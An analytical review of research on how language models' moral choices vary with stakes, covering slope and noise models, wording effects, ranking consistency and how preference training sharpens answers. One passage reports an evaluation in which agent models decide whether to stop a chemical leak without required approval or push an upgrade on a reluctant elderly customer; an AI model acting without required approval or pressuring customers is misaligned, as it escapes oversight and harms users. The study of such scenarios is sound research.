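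These participants named sums of money, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a choice between "keep" and "break". It applies most naturally to ratings. If a language model works in a similar way, uncertainty should make its ratings change less with the loss, which lowers g and therefore k. A more complicated description of the loss should also flatten the curve.

But Enke and Graeber point out that the same equation would hold if people deliberated with probability λ and otherwise answered at random. In a two-way choice, the lapse rate ε accounts for those random answers. This kind of uncertainty would not change k, and would look like a shallow slope only if the fit left out lapses.

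The link between uncertainty and flat responses seems to be general. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 31 experiments with 8,200 participants and found the link in 93% of the experiments. On average, responsiveness fell by a third as stated uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%. Many of the tasks, such as those on fairness and saving, had no objectively correct answer, so they resemble the dilemma about the secret more than judgments of acceleration do. The effect was only a quarter as large when the researchers compared people by their overall uncertainty, which suggests that much of it depends on the particular decision. The slope of a language model's curve may also depend on the particular decision, since *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that the location of a model's curve was stable across tasks but its slope was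 not.

Zhang's costly-information model, in which sharper distinctions take more effort, predicts more specifically that higher rewards will steepen the curve without moving its midpoint and reduce lapses at each end. In the simulation described earlier, higher rewards cut those lapses from about 21% to 1% (a fall in ε from about 0.42 to 0.02 in the notation used here).

If this account holds for a language model, k should rise, ε should fall and μ should stay the same when the prompt makes a good decision more important or when reasoning makes fine distinctions easier. If the slope is instead gradual because the two sides are nearly equal or because people disagree, there is no obvious reason why extra effort would steepen it.

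The available evidence gives this prediction little support. Enke and colleagues increased participants' incentives tenfold and saw no meaningful change in uncertainty or responsiveness, though the sums were modest. Huang found that reasoning narrowed the curves of Claude models but not GPT models. However, those curves covered different dilemmas rather than different levels of a single stake. An experiment that varied only the reasoning budget within one dilemma would be a better test.

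### Whether divided answers are more human

Another argument for gradual curves is that people are often torn over moral dilemmas, so a less certain model should choose more like them. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) appears to confirm this. The researchers gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, which must hit one group or another. The groups differed on nine dimensions, including age, number and whether they were obeying the law. The researchers then randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the models' attention weights, which control how much each part of a text affects the processing of the others. At 10%, the preferences of 24 models moved closer to those of people in an earlier survey, and those of seven moved further away.

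The paper's own measurements don't fit its description of this as the result of reducing overconfidence. They use entropy, which for a choice between two options runs from 0 bits, when one option is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The average entropy within a scenario hardly changed, but the entropy of the models' choices over all scenarios taken together rose.

Suppose a model picks the first group in every scenario, so its entropy is zero both overall and within each scenario. If it then picks the first group in half the scenarios and the second group in the other half, but always gives the same answer to a given scenario, the overall entropy rises to 1 bit while the entropy within each scenario stays at zero. A gradual slope requires divided answers to the same scenario, and on average the disruption did not make those answers more divided. The improvement coincided with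 choices that depended more on the scenario, which is also compatible with steep curves.

Another result in the same study gives less support for reading uncertainty from choice probabilities. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions, and confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. If divided answers showed that a model had recognised a hard question, one would expect the models to be less confident about swerving, and confidence to vary more between dimensions than between models.

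*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave each model 14 choices between two patients, 60 times each, and found that models rarely give divided answers. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6.2%. The human figure measures disagreement between people, though, and each person may have been quite sure. Comparing it with the models' figures therefore tests whether models reproduce a population's disagreement, which these models mostly did not.

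The models rarely chose to flip a coin, which is better evidence about doubt within a single decision. Rewording the coin-flip option as "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models learned to express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. So a model can learn to express indecision about as often as people do without learning which cases people are undecided about.

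### Looking for an independent sign of uncertainty

A shallow slope is evidence of uncertainty only if the model also shows uncertainty in another way, such as by stating low confidence or abstaining when given the option. The slope itself measures only how the model's answers divide between the choices.

Models sometimes abstain more readily than the kidney study suggests. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing pairs of values in the abstract. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral. One explanation is that a bare comparison, such as truthfulness against creativity, leaves out the details that would decide it. But some Mistral models also gave neutral answers to nearly all of the study's detailed dilemmas, while Llama models mostly picked a side, so the model matters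 too.

When Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of a model's ranking of values, the ranking usually agreed better with the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that the model abstained where its preferences were weak, as the view requires.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Randomness, Not Representation (2025)*, GPT-4o rated lives in different countries equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked them without the midpoint. Forced choices can therefore hide a judgment that two things are equal. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare (2026)* found that adding "prefer not to answer" rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points, and that how often a model abstained was a poor predictor of how biased its other answers were.

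Stated confidence has been studied less in this setting. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct (2026)* found that the variants of a dilemma with lower confidence ratings also had more answers without a definite choice. But it had only 31 responses from one small model and did not repeat any prompt.

The confidence question also needs careful wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior (2026)* showed models their own earlier answers and asked how likely these were to be correct, which makes sense for factual questions but not for a dilemma without a known answer. Enke and Graeber's question about one's own best decision would be easier to adapt. A researcher could also ask a model to forecast how often it will put one value before another, then compare the forecast with how often it actually does so. *Strangers to Themselves (2026)*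 asked models for such a forecast across 100 similar situations, but its prompt added that real behaviour is "rarely all-or-nothing", which could lead a model whose choices are abrupt to give a graded forecast.

None of these studies compared a model's slope with its confidence or abstentions as a single stake rose. Researchers could do this with the dilemma about the secret by asking each model, at every loss from 0 to 10 thousand dollars, for a forced choice, a confidence rating and, in separate conversations, an answer with "too close to call" as a third option. The gradual model chooses "break" between 10% and 90% of the time for losses from about $600 to $9,400. If its slope reflects uncertainty, its confidence should be low over most of that range, while the abrupt model's confidence should drop only near $5,000. A drop at the midpoint alone would be weak evidence, since both models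 are evenly split there. To support the uncertainty view, the drop in confidence has to be wider for models with wider curves, preferably across many models and dilemmas.

The gradual model could easily fail this test. At a loss of $3,000, it might answer "break" in 13 conversations and "keep" in 37, and report 95% confidence in all 50. Its curve would be as shallow as a hesitant adviser's, even though none of its answers showed hesitation.

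## The view that a shallow slope shows noise or inconsistency

Suppose two people present the gradual model with the dilemma about the secret, in the same words and with the same loss of $3,000. In about 39% of such pairs (2 × 0.27 × 0.73), the model will advise one to keep the secret and the other to reveal it, though nothing in their situations explains the difference. On the view that a shallow slope is noise, it doesn't matter whether the model was uncertain, found the two sides nearly equal or was reproducing a disagreement among people, because in each case a random draw decided the advice without either person knowing.

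A model can be uncertain without giving opposite verdicts. It could tell both people that the case is close, or advise both to wait. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) measures decisiveness in a way that allows for this, scoring a model that consistently waits for human input as highly as one that consistently acts. A lottery may be a fair way to settle a tie, but that only defends divided answers near the midpoint, where the abrupt model divides its answers too. It is harder to defend advising one person in four to break a confidence when the model's usual advice is to keep it.

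This argument shows that the verdicts are arbitrary over a wide range of losses, but not that the slope carries no information about the model's values. To argue that it carries none, defenders of the view can cite a problem that economists have long faced when they infer values from choices.

### Weak caring or noisy choosing

The standard economic model of choice, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden, gives each option a value and adds a random error. The chooser takes whichever option has the higher total. In the dilemma about the secret, let breaking the confidence be worth w·x, where w is the weight on each thousand dollars of loss, and let keeping it be worth c. If the errors have scale b and the usual bell-like (Gumbel) distribution, then

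P(break) = σ((w·x − c)/b)

This is the choice curve without lapses. Its midpoint is μ = c/w and its slope is k = w/b, where w is the weight on the loss and b is the size of the noise.

A model with w = 1, c = 5 and b = 2 has a slope of 0.5 and a midpoint of $5,000. A model with w = 0.25, c = 1.25 and b = 0.5 has exactly the same curve. Its weights on the loss and the promise are a quarter as large, but so is the noise in its choices. No number of repeated answers could distinguish the two models. The midpoint doesn't have this problem, because the noise cancels out of it.

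Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the same result for choices under uncertainty. Multiplying every utility by a constant and dividing the chooser's sensitivity to utility by that constant leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Helzner therefore fixes the top and bottom of the utility scale in advance, which gives sensitivity a definite value, but only relative to that convention. For this reason, Helzner compares sensitivities within one experimental design and declines to rank models by how rational they are. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) tests its method on a simulated decision maker whose utility and noise are known, and even then scores the estimates on the ratio of the two.

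Researchers can observe one part of the noise in language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the rule by which a language model draws its next word has the same form as the economic model, with the language model's internal scores as the values and the sampling temperature as the scale of the errors. With an open-weight model, researchers can remove the random draw by reading the scores directly, but they still don't know how large a difference in score corresponds to a given difference in value. Buchanan and Foster therefore measure a model's attitude to risk as a ratio of two coefficients, in which that unknown factor cancels.

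Separate graded ratings, which supply g in the formula k = g/s, also help, although the rating scale has arbitrary units of its own.

### What a precision parameter separates

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate preferences and noise together. They had three open-weight models play games about shared resources with a scripted partner. In each round, a model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of them ten times each.

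Abels and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model put on money, equality and the environment, along with several features of its decision-making. In simplified form, their rule for the probability of an action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)·exp(β·Vₐ)/Σ exp(β·V) + ε/n

Here Vₐ is the value of action a under the estimated weights, n is the number of available actions, β is the precision and ε is the lapse rate. The sum covers all n actions. With two actions, the rule is the same as the choice curve in the first section. The full version also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action.

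The rule can separate lapses from low precision because low precision mostly affects choices between actions of similar value, whereas lapses occur even when one action is far better. The rule can also recover the relative weights. If a model is evenly split between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit, that unit is worth two tokens to it, however noisy its choices are.

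The rule still can't separate the overall strength of a model's preferences from the noise in its choices, so Abels and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1. A model whose preferences were all half as strong would therefore appear half as precise.

With a single stake, this convention only relabels the slope. If w and c must add up to 1 in the dilemma about the secret, then w = 1/(1 + μ) and β = k(1 + μ). The gradual model has a precision of 3 and the abrupt model a precision of 30, a tenfold difference that matches the one between their slopes. In the games, the weights and the precision also had to account for hundreds of different trade-offs. The joint fit predicted new scenarios better than a fit that assumed nearly error-free choices, so the extra parameters captured something about the models' behavior.

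Abels and colleagues caution that the joint fit doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, and that low precision may reflect poor evaluation of the options as well as random selection among them. They also used only one description of each game, so their data couldn't show whether a model's preferences shifted with the description.

### How averaging flattens a curve

Researchers often average over several wordings of a dilemma so that their results don't depend on any single wording. Averaging can turn a set of steep curves into one shallow curve.

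To see how, imagine that a model compares the loss with a threshold each time it answers, and says "break" if the loss is higher. For one wording, the threshold varies from run to run around the midpoint μ. It follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²s²/3. Now let the midpoint itself vary across wordings with a standard deviation of τ. If the two kinds of variation are independent, their variances add up to π²s²/3 + τ². The pooled curve isn't exactly logistic, but the logistic curve with the same variance has a width of

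s(pooled) ≈ √(s² + 3τ²/π²)

With s = 0.2 and τ = 2, the pooled width is 1.12. The slope falls from 5 to about 0.9, even though the model switches sharply under every wording.

For example, suppose a model has a slope of 5 per thousand dollars under each of five wordings, with midpoints at losses of $2,000, $4,000, $5,000, $6,000 and $8,000. At a loss of $3,000, the model breaks the promise under only the first wording, so the pooled share is 20%. At $7,000, it does so under four of the five, and the share is 80%. A logistic curve fitted to the pooled answers at losses from $0 to $10,000, in steps of $1,000, has a slope of only 0.86 per thousand dollars. A researcher who saw only this curve might conclude that the model weighs the loss gradually against the promise, although its answers rarely vary when the wording stays the same.

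When τ is much larger than s, the formula reduces to a slope of about 1.8/τ. The pooled slope then measures differences between wordings and depends very little on variation between runs. Even the gradual model's pooled slope of 0.5 could come from a slope of 5 under every wording, with midpoints that vary across wordings with a standard deviation of about $3,600.

The simplest case is reversing the order of the answers, which gives just two midpoints. A model that leans towards whichever answer comes first might switch at $7,000 when "keep" comes first and at $3,000 when "break" does. The standard deviation of the midpoints is again $2,000, and the fitted slope is again 0.86. But the plotted shares look different, because the model always picks the first answer between the two midpoints, so the average over both orders stays at 50% there. GPT-4o's label-driven choice between a car and $3,000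 would lie on such a plateau. Huang's formula treats the effect of the question's form in the same way, with midpoints at −m and m.

Buchanan and Foster found something similar when twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Moving an option to a different position could change the value a model gave it. The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences, which the slope depends on, was not.

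### Opposite verdicts from agents

Libert and colleagues measured variation between wordings and between runs in the same experiment. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the role of an agent in three scenarios:

- An agent that monitors a chemical plant must decide whether to stop a leak without the approval its instructions require.
- A support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost.
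- An agent for a financial service must decide whether to answer a question about data policy or only link to the policy, as its instructions prefer.

Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, such as the price of the upgrade. Libert and colleagues ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times and calculated three scores, all between 0 and 1.

Stability, S, is high if different wordings produce the same verdicts. Monotonicity, M, is 1 if the share of verdicts never reverses direction as the stakes rise. Decisiveness, D, is

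D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p)

where p is the share of runs in which the model acts at a given level of stakes. D is 1 if every share is 0% or 100%, and 0 if every share is 50%.

Most models passed the monotonicity test, with only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs scoring below 0.9. Low decisiveness was more common. In the data policy scenario, six of the nine models had a D below 0.20, as would a model that answered the question in 28% to 72% of runs at every level. Changing only the wording moved the share of one verdict by up to 99 percentage points, with the largest shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

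D is related to the slope by a short calculation. A choice curve without lapses rises at a rate of k·P(1 − P), so P(1 − P) equals the rate of rise divided by k. If the curve climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within the tested range, its total rise is about 1, and the area under P(1 − P) is about 1/k. Dividing by the length of the range, R, gives the average, and therefore

D ≈ 1 − 4/(kR)

For the abrupt model, with k = 5 and R = 10, D is about 0.92. The formula gives 0.2 for the gradual model, but that is too low because its curve hasn't flattened at either end of the range. Calculating D directly from the eleven losses gives 0.36.

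In the formula, D depends on the researcher's choice of stakes as well as on the model. If R doubles, D rises even though the model hasn't changed. D can also be low when there is no transition. Most models' answers about data policy hardly changed with the stakes, so their low scores there reflect flat curves near 50%, which have no useful midpoint.

Libert and colleagues also average over the wordings before they calculate D, so two models can have the same D for different reasons, as in the hypothetical pair below.

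| Model | Behavior at every level of stakes | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | acts in 60% of runs under every wording | 0.04 | 1 |
| Wording-driven | always acts under three wordings and never under the other two | 0.04 | 0 |

The wording-driven model always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, yet it scores as badly on D as a model that answers at random with the same overall probability p. The variance of the pooled answers, p(1 − p), is the sum of the average variance within wordings and the variance between wordings. D depends only on this total, so it has to be read together with S.

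The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's shortfall in D comes from differences between wordings and how much from variation between runs of the same prompt. In the data policy scenario, Llama 3.3 had a D of 0.15 and an S of 0.59, and wording accounts for only about a fifth of the shortfall. In the upgrade scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a D of 0.83 and an S of 0.76, and wording accounts for about a third. By contrast, the two wordings that produced Sonnet's gap of 99 points must each have led to nearly unanimous verdicts, so runs of the same prompt varied little.

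Libert and colleagues also ran versions in which extra information settled the dilemma, for example by giving the agent permission to act. Sonnet had a perfect D in the original data policy scenario because it answered the customer's question at every level of stakes. But it often kept answering even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 had low scores for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness in the original scenario, yet it got all the settled versions right. So noisy verdicts on an open dilemma don't always mean that a model is insensitive to reasons. Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 did poorly on both the open dilemma and the settled versions.

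Libert and colleagues leave open whether these models have a settled policy that noise obscures or no settled policy. Comparing more than two options can provide some evidence, because answers that come from one underlying ranking have to be consistent with one another.

### One noisy ranking or several

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models compare violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each question described two wrongs and asked which was worse. The questions drew on six sets of seven wrongs, arranged by severity, and presented each pair in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output for the first word, so random sampling did not affect the results.

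They tested two explanations for divided answers. A model might have one ranking and sometimes depart from it, in which case it should choose the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair. Or it might have several rankings and draw one of them each time it answers. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the probabilities would then have to satisfy

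P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options, along with some further conditions when there are seven.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. If it always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, its answers fit a single noisy ranking but not a mixture. If it chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time, its answers fit a mixture but not a single ranking.

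The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. This is far more than chance would produce, since only about one in 400 patterns of preference among seven options contains no cycles. But the rankings were mostly weak. Only eight sets still fitted a single ranking when the model had to follow it at least 90% of the time in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

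The economic model behind the slope is a special case of a mixture, because fixed values plus random errors produce a ranking on each occasion. The result for mixtures therefore applies to it too. In 47 of the 60 sets, no version of the economic model could have produced the exact probabilities. The test is strict, however, because even a small violation counts as a failure. A bias towards the first option could also cause violations without any change in how the language model ranks the principles.

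There was clear evidence that the order of presentation affected the models' choices. In 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs in reverse order changed either the ranking or the choices that violated it. With one set of seven wrongs, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst, but as the second-least bad when the order was reversed. The models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their choices more orderly.

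When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models passed both tests and had almost the same ranking, with harm to physical care first and disloyalty last. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averaged probabilities but not on any individual set. If the probabilities in every set fit a mixture, their average does too, and averaging can also cancel out violations in sets that don't fit one. So averaging can make a model's preferences look more orderly than they are, just as it can make sharp switches look like gradual weighing.

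Other kinds of choice may be more orderly. In Buchanan and Foster's study, where the portfolios differed only in expected return and risk, the models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. This suggests that a single ranking with noise describes some choices better than others, and that researchers should check whether it fits before they interpret a slope.

### Repeating runs within each wording

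To separate the sources of a shallow slope, researchers need several wordings of a dilemma and repeated runs of each. For the dilemma about the secret, they could write ten versions and ask each 50 times at each of the eleven losses, which gives 5,500 answers. They would then fit a separate curve to each version. The typical width of these curves, s, measures variation between runs of the same prompt, and the spread of their midpoints, τ, measures the effect of wording. If answer order varies, each order should count as a separate version.

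Using a new wording for every answer would not distinguish the random model from the wording-driven model. At a given loss, both would give one answer about 60% of the time, and no wording would have a second answer to compare with the first.

The number of runs per wording also affects whether a wording effect can be detected. Suppose that at a loss of $5,000, five wordings lead to "break" in 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of runs. The variance between these shares is 0.00625. With 100 runs per wording, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0025. That leaves 0.00375 for the effect of wording, or a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With only 10 runs per wording, chance would produce a variance of about 0.025, four times the observed variance, so there would be no sign of a wording effect. Libert and colleagues subtract the variance due to chance when they calculate S.

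A majority vote over repeated runs of one prompt can reduce run-to-run variation, but it changes almost nothing when a model's answer depends on the wording. At a loss of $3,000, the gradual model answers "keep" 73% of the time. If its divided answers come from run-to-run variation, taking the majority of 11 answers raises this to about 95% and makes the slope at the midpoint nearly three times as steep.

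Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found variation that repeated calls did not remove. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the answers came from one set of values, the two questions would give matching results on average, but the results showed large disagreements.

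A nested design removes the flattening that comes from pooling, but the slope under each wording is still a weight divided by noise. Libert and colleagues' data have the right structure for such an analysis, but they cover only five levels of stakes. A sharp switch would usually fall between two of these levels, so the data would give only a lower limit on its slope.

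## The view that steepness is produced by preference training

A slope that stays steep under every wording could still be weak evidence of conviction, because preference training alone can steepen a curve. Suppose 62% of the raters, the people who compare pairs of answers for this training, would break the confidence at a loss of $7,000. "Break" then earns the higher reward, so a model trained on their judgments scores best by giving that answer nearly always, rather than 62% of the time.

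### How the reward and the penalty set the slope

The developer usually starts by fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The first answer's score minus the second's is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. The penalty is the KL weight η times the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

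In the dilemma about the secret, let P₀ be the probability of "break" before this training and P the probability afterwards. Training maximises

P·r(break) + (1 − P)·r(keep) − η·[P·ln(P/P₀) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − P₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

log-odds of P = log-odds of P₀ + (r(break) − r(keep))/η

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general result that, for any number of answers, the best distribution is proportional to the starting distribution times exp(r/η).

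Now suppose that the starting model has a choice curve with slope k_ref and midpoint μ_ref, and that the raters as a group have one with slope k_h and midpoint μ_h. If the reward model has learned the raters' curve exactly, the difference in reward is k_h(x − μ_h). The trained model's log-odds are then

k_ref(x − μ_ref) + k_h(x − μ_h)/η

This is still a straight line in x, so the trained model has a choice curve too, with

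k = k_ref + k_h/η

μ = (k_ref·μ_ref + (k_h/η)·μ_h)/k

The new midpoint is an average of the two old ones, each weighted by its contribution to the slope.

If the starting model has a slope of 0.3 and a midpoint of $4,000, the raters have a slope of 0.5 and a midpoint of $6,000, and η = 0.1, then the trained model has a slope of 0.3 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.3 and a midpoint of (0.3 × 4 + 5 × 6)/5.3 ≈ 5.89, or $5,890. The raters have the same slope as the gradual model in the earlier sections, and the trained model is slightly steeper than the abrupt model in those sections.

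| Loss (thousand dollars) | Raters: share of "break" | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 57% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 71% | 99.7% |

At $6,000 the raters are evenly split, so the reward favours neither answer and the model keeps its starting share.

If the developer lowers η to 0.01, the slope rises to 50.3, but the midpoint moves by only about $100, to $5,990. Two models trained on the same raters could therefore have nearly the same midpoint but a tenfold difference in slope, because of a setting unrelated to secrets or losses. With η fixed, the slope still depends on the raters, and the trained curve is steeper for a dilemma on which people change sides more sharply.

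Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result in terms of votes. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the trained model gives it a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/η). They put typical values of η between 0.01 and 0.1, so the raters' shares are raised to a power between 10 and 100. If raters split 80 to 20 between two answers that start out equally likely, η = 0.1 makes the odds 4¹⁰, about a million to one. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, because DPO has the same optimum.

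The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into a reward for variety in the answers and a reward for closeness to the starting model, each with its own weight. If ω is the weight on variety, the new optimum multiplies the trained log-odds by η/ω. With ω = 1, the slope in the example falls from 5.3 to 0.53 and the midpoint stays at $5,890.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On two sets of factual multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's probabilities a worse guide to how often it was right. When the method gave more weight to variety, the probabilities became a better guide than they had been before preference training, and accuracy was similar.

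They don't recommend removing all the sharpening, because text quality drops when ω is large. Some sharpening may also be useful. In one of their datasets, raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. Where it is, sharpening works like a majority vote. If the raters' slope of 0.5 reflects carelessness as well as real disagreement, a steeper curve could be closer to their considered views.

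However, a steep curve loses information. The trained model outputs "break" more than 99% of the time at both $7,000 and $8,000, although the raters found the $7,000 case closer. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* for training systems to give accurate probabilities and applying preferences afterwards, unless that second step is too demanding for the user. A model trained this way could output a 62–38 split and let the adviser decide whether to follow the majority.

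### Mode collapse and the taste for typical text

Researchers disagree about the cause of mode collapse, the concentration of a trained model's answers on a few favourites. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as counteracting the collapse. The formula for k supports the second account, since the slope grows without limit as η falls to zero and the penalty disappears. Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that the ordinary penalty preserves variety only by keeping the model close to its starting point.

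*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings, such as a low η, tend to define a target with a single peak. Even a model that reached this target perfectly would lack variety, so better optimization wouldn't help.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause, the raters' own preferences. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so they may reward an answer just for being typical. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. Rated helpfulness rose with the probability that a base model gave the text, with a weight α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

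In this model of training, the bias raises the starting probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/η. With α = 0.57 and η = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the raters judged "keep" and "break" equally good on the merits, the slope would rise from 0.3 to about 2.0, while the midpoint would stay at $4,000. Amplifying the raters' majority, by contrast, pulls the midpoint towards the raters' own midpoint of $6,000. This γ is only illustrative, because α comes from ratings of whole responses for helpfulness, not from one-word moral verdicts.

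Choices between equally good options show most clearly that a model can give a firm answer without conviction. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on picking one of 30 numbers, and read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. The probabilities were less even after tuning in all 15 models. But the base model's most probable number did not predict the tuned model's, which is hard to explain by typical text alone.

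*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the distribution they were asked to produce. In some cases the log-odds gap exceeded 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Slocum and colleagues derive a gap of about this size for an 80–20 majority.

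Zhang and colleagues use this ability by asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. When they asked for US states, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text. A researcher could do the same with the secret by asking the model how probable each verdict is at each loss. If the stated probabilities changed gradually while the forced choices switched abruptly, the steepness would probably arise when the model turns its estimate into an answer.

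### A shifted default

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, along with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 business dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option fits the model developers' published aims, such as safety or honesty, and the other serves the company. For example, a food factory whose tests show rising but still legal contamination must either halt production or continue while monitoring it. Each model answered each dilemma 50 times. The base Llama chose the option that fits the developers' aims in an average share of 0.49 of its answers, compared with 0.89 for the tuned Llama and 1.00 for both GPT and Claude.

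Each dilemma had a single fixed stake, so we can't tell from these figures whether the slope changed. A shift in the midpoint could produce them just as well as a steeper slope. Suppose the raters slightly prefer "keep", by 55 to 45, whatever the loss. The difference in reward is then about −0.2, and with η = 0.1 training subtracts 2 from the log-odds at every stake. The starting model's slope stays at 0.3, but its midpoint moves from $4,000 to about $10,700, outside the range of the experiment. At a loss of $4,000, the share of "keep" rises from 50% to 88%, much like the change in Llama.

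Park's other results fit a shift in the curves' midpoints better than a steepening around the old ones. If tuning had only made the curves steeper, dilemmas where the base model leaned towards the company's option would have moved further that way. In ten of the 20 dilemmas, the base model did not favour the aligned option. After tuning, the aligned option had a majority in nine of those ten.

Park also added pressure towards the company's option, from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Where a model had at first favoured the aligned option, the pressure reversed its majority in 67% of cases for the base Llama, 9% for the tuned Llama, 25% for GPT and 2% for Claude. Park interprets the low rates as rigidity, which is right in practical terms, but the tuned Llama moved at least as much as the base one in log-odds. Its average share of the aligned option fell from 0.92 to 0.82,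 a drop of about 0.9 in log-odds, while the base model's fell from 0.58 to 0.43, a drop of about 0.6.

This calculation is rough because it uses averages over different sets of dilemmas. It suggests that the tuned model rarely reversed because it started far from its midpoint, not because it ignored the pressure. If pressure works like a stake, tuning increased the slope by about half, compared with a nearly eighteenfold increase in the worked example.

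### Comparisons before and after training

Preference training is also only one of the stages between a base model and a finished one. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at successive stages of a public training recipe called Tulu 3. The variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, a form of preference training. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore removed more than half of the original variety before preference training began.

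Supervised fine-tuning does not necessarily have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers can be too varied or too uniform, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in either case.

For values, too, supervised fine-tuning seems to matter more than preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions, on topics such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances, often early in that stage, and preference training on two popular datasets changed them little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly differed in style rather than stance.

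Bhatia and colleagues call the later changes minimal, but neutral answers fell in all their results for three training methods and three topics, by 5 to 24 percentage points. One would expect a fall if preference training makes models more decisive.

They then built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers did take opposite sides. DPO strongly reinforced a stance that was already common after supervised fine-tuning, but moved the model only partway towards an uncommon one. PPO, a reinforcement learning method with an explicit KL penalty, left the stances almost unchanged. So preference training can amplify a leaning when the data contain a clear contrast in values, but ordinary preference data may not contain one.

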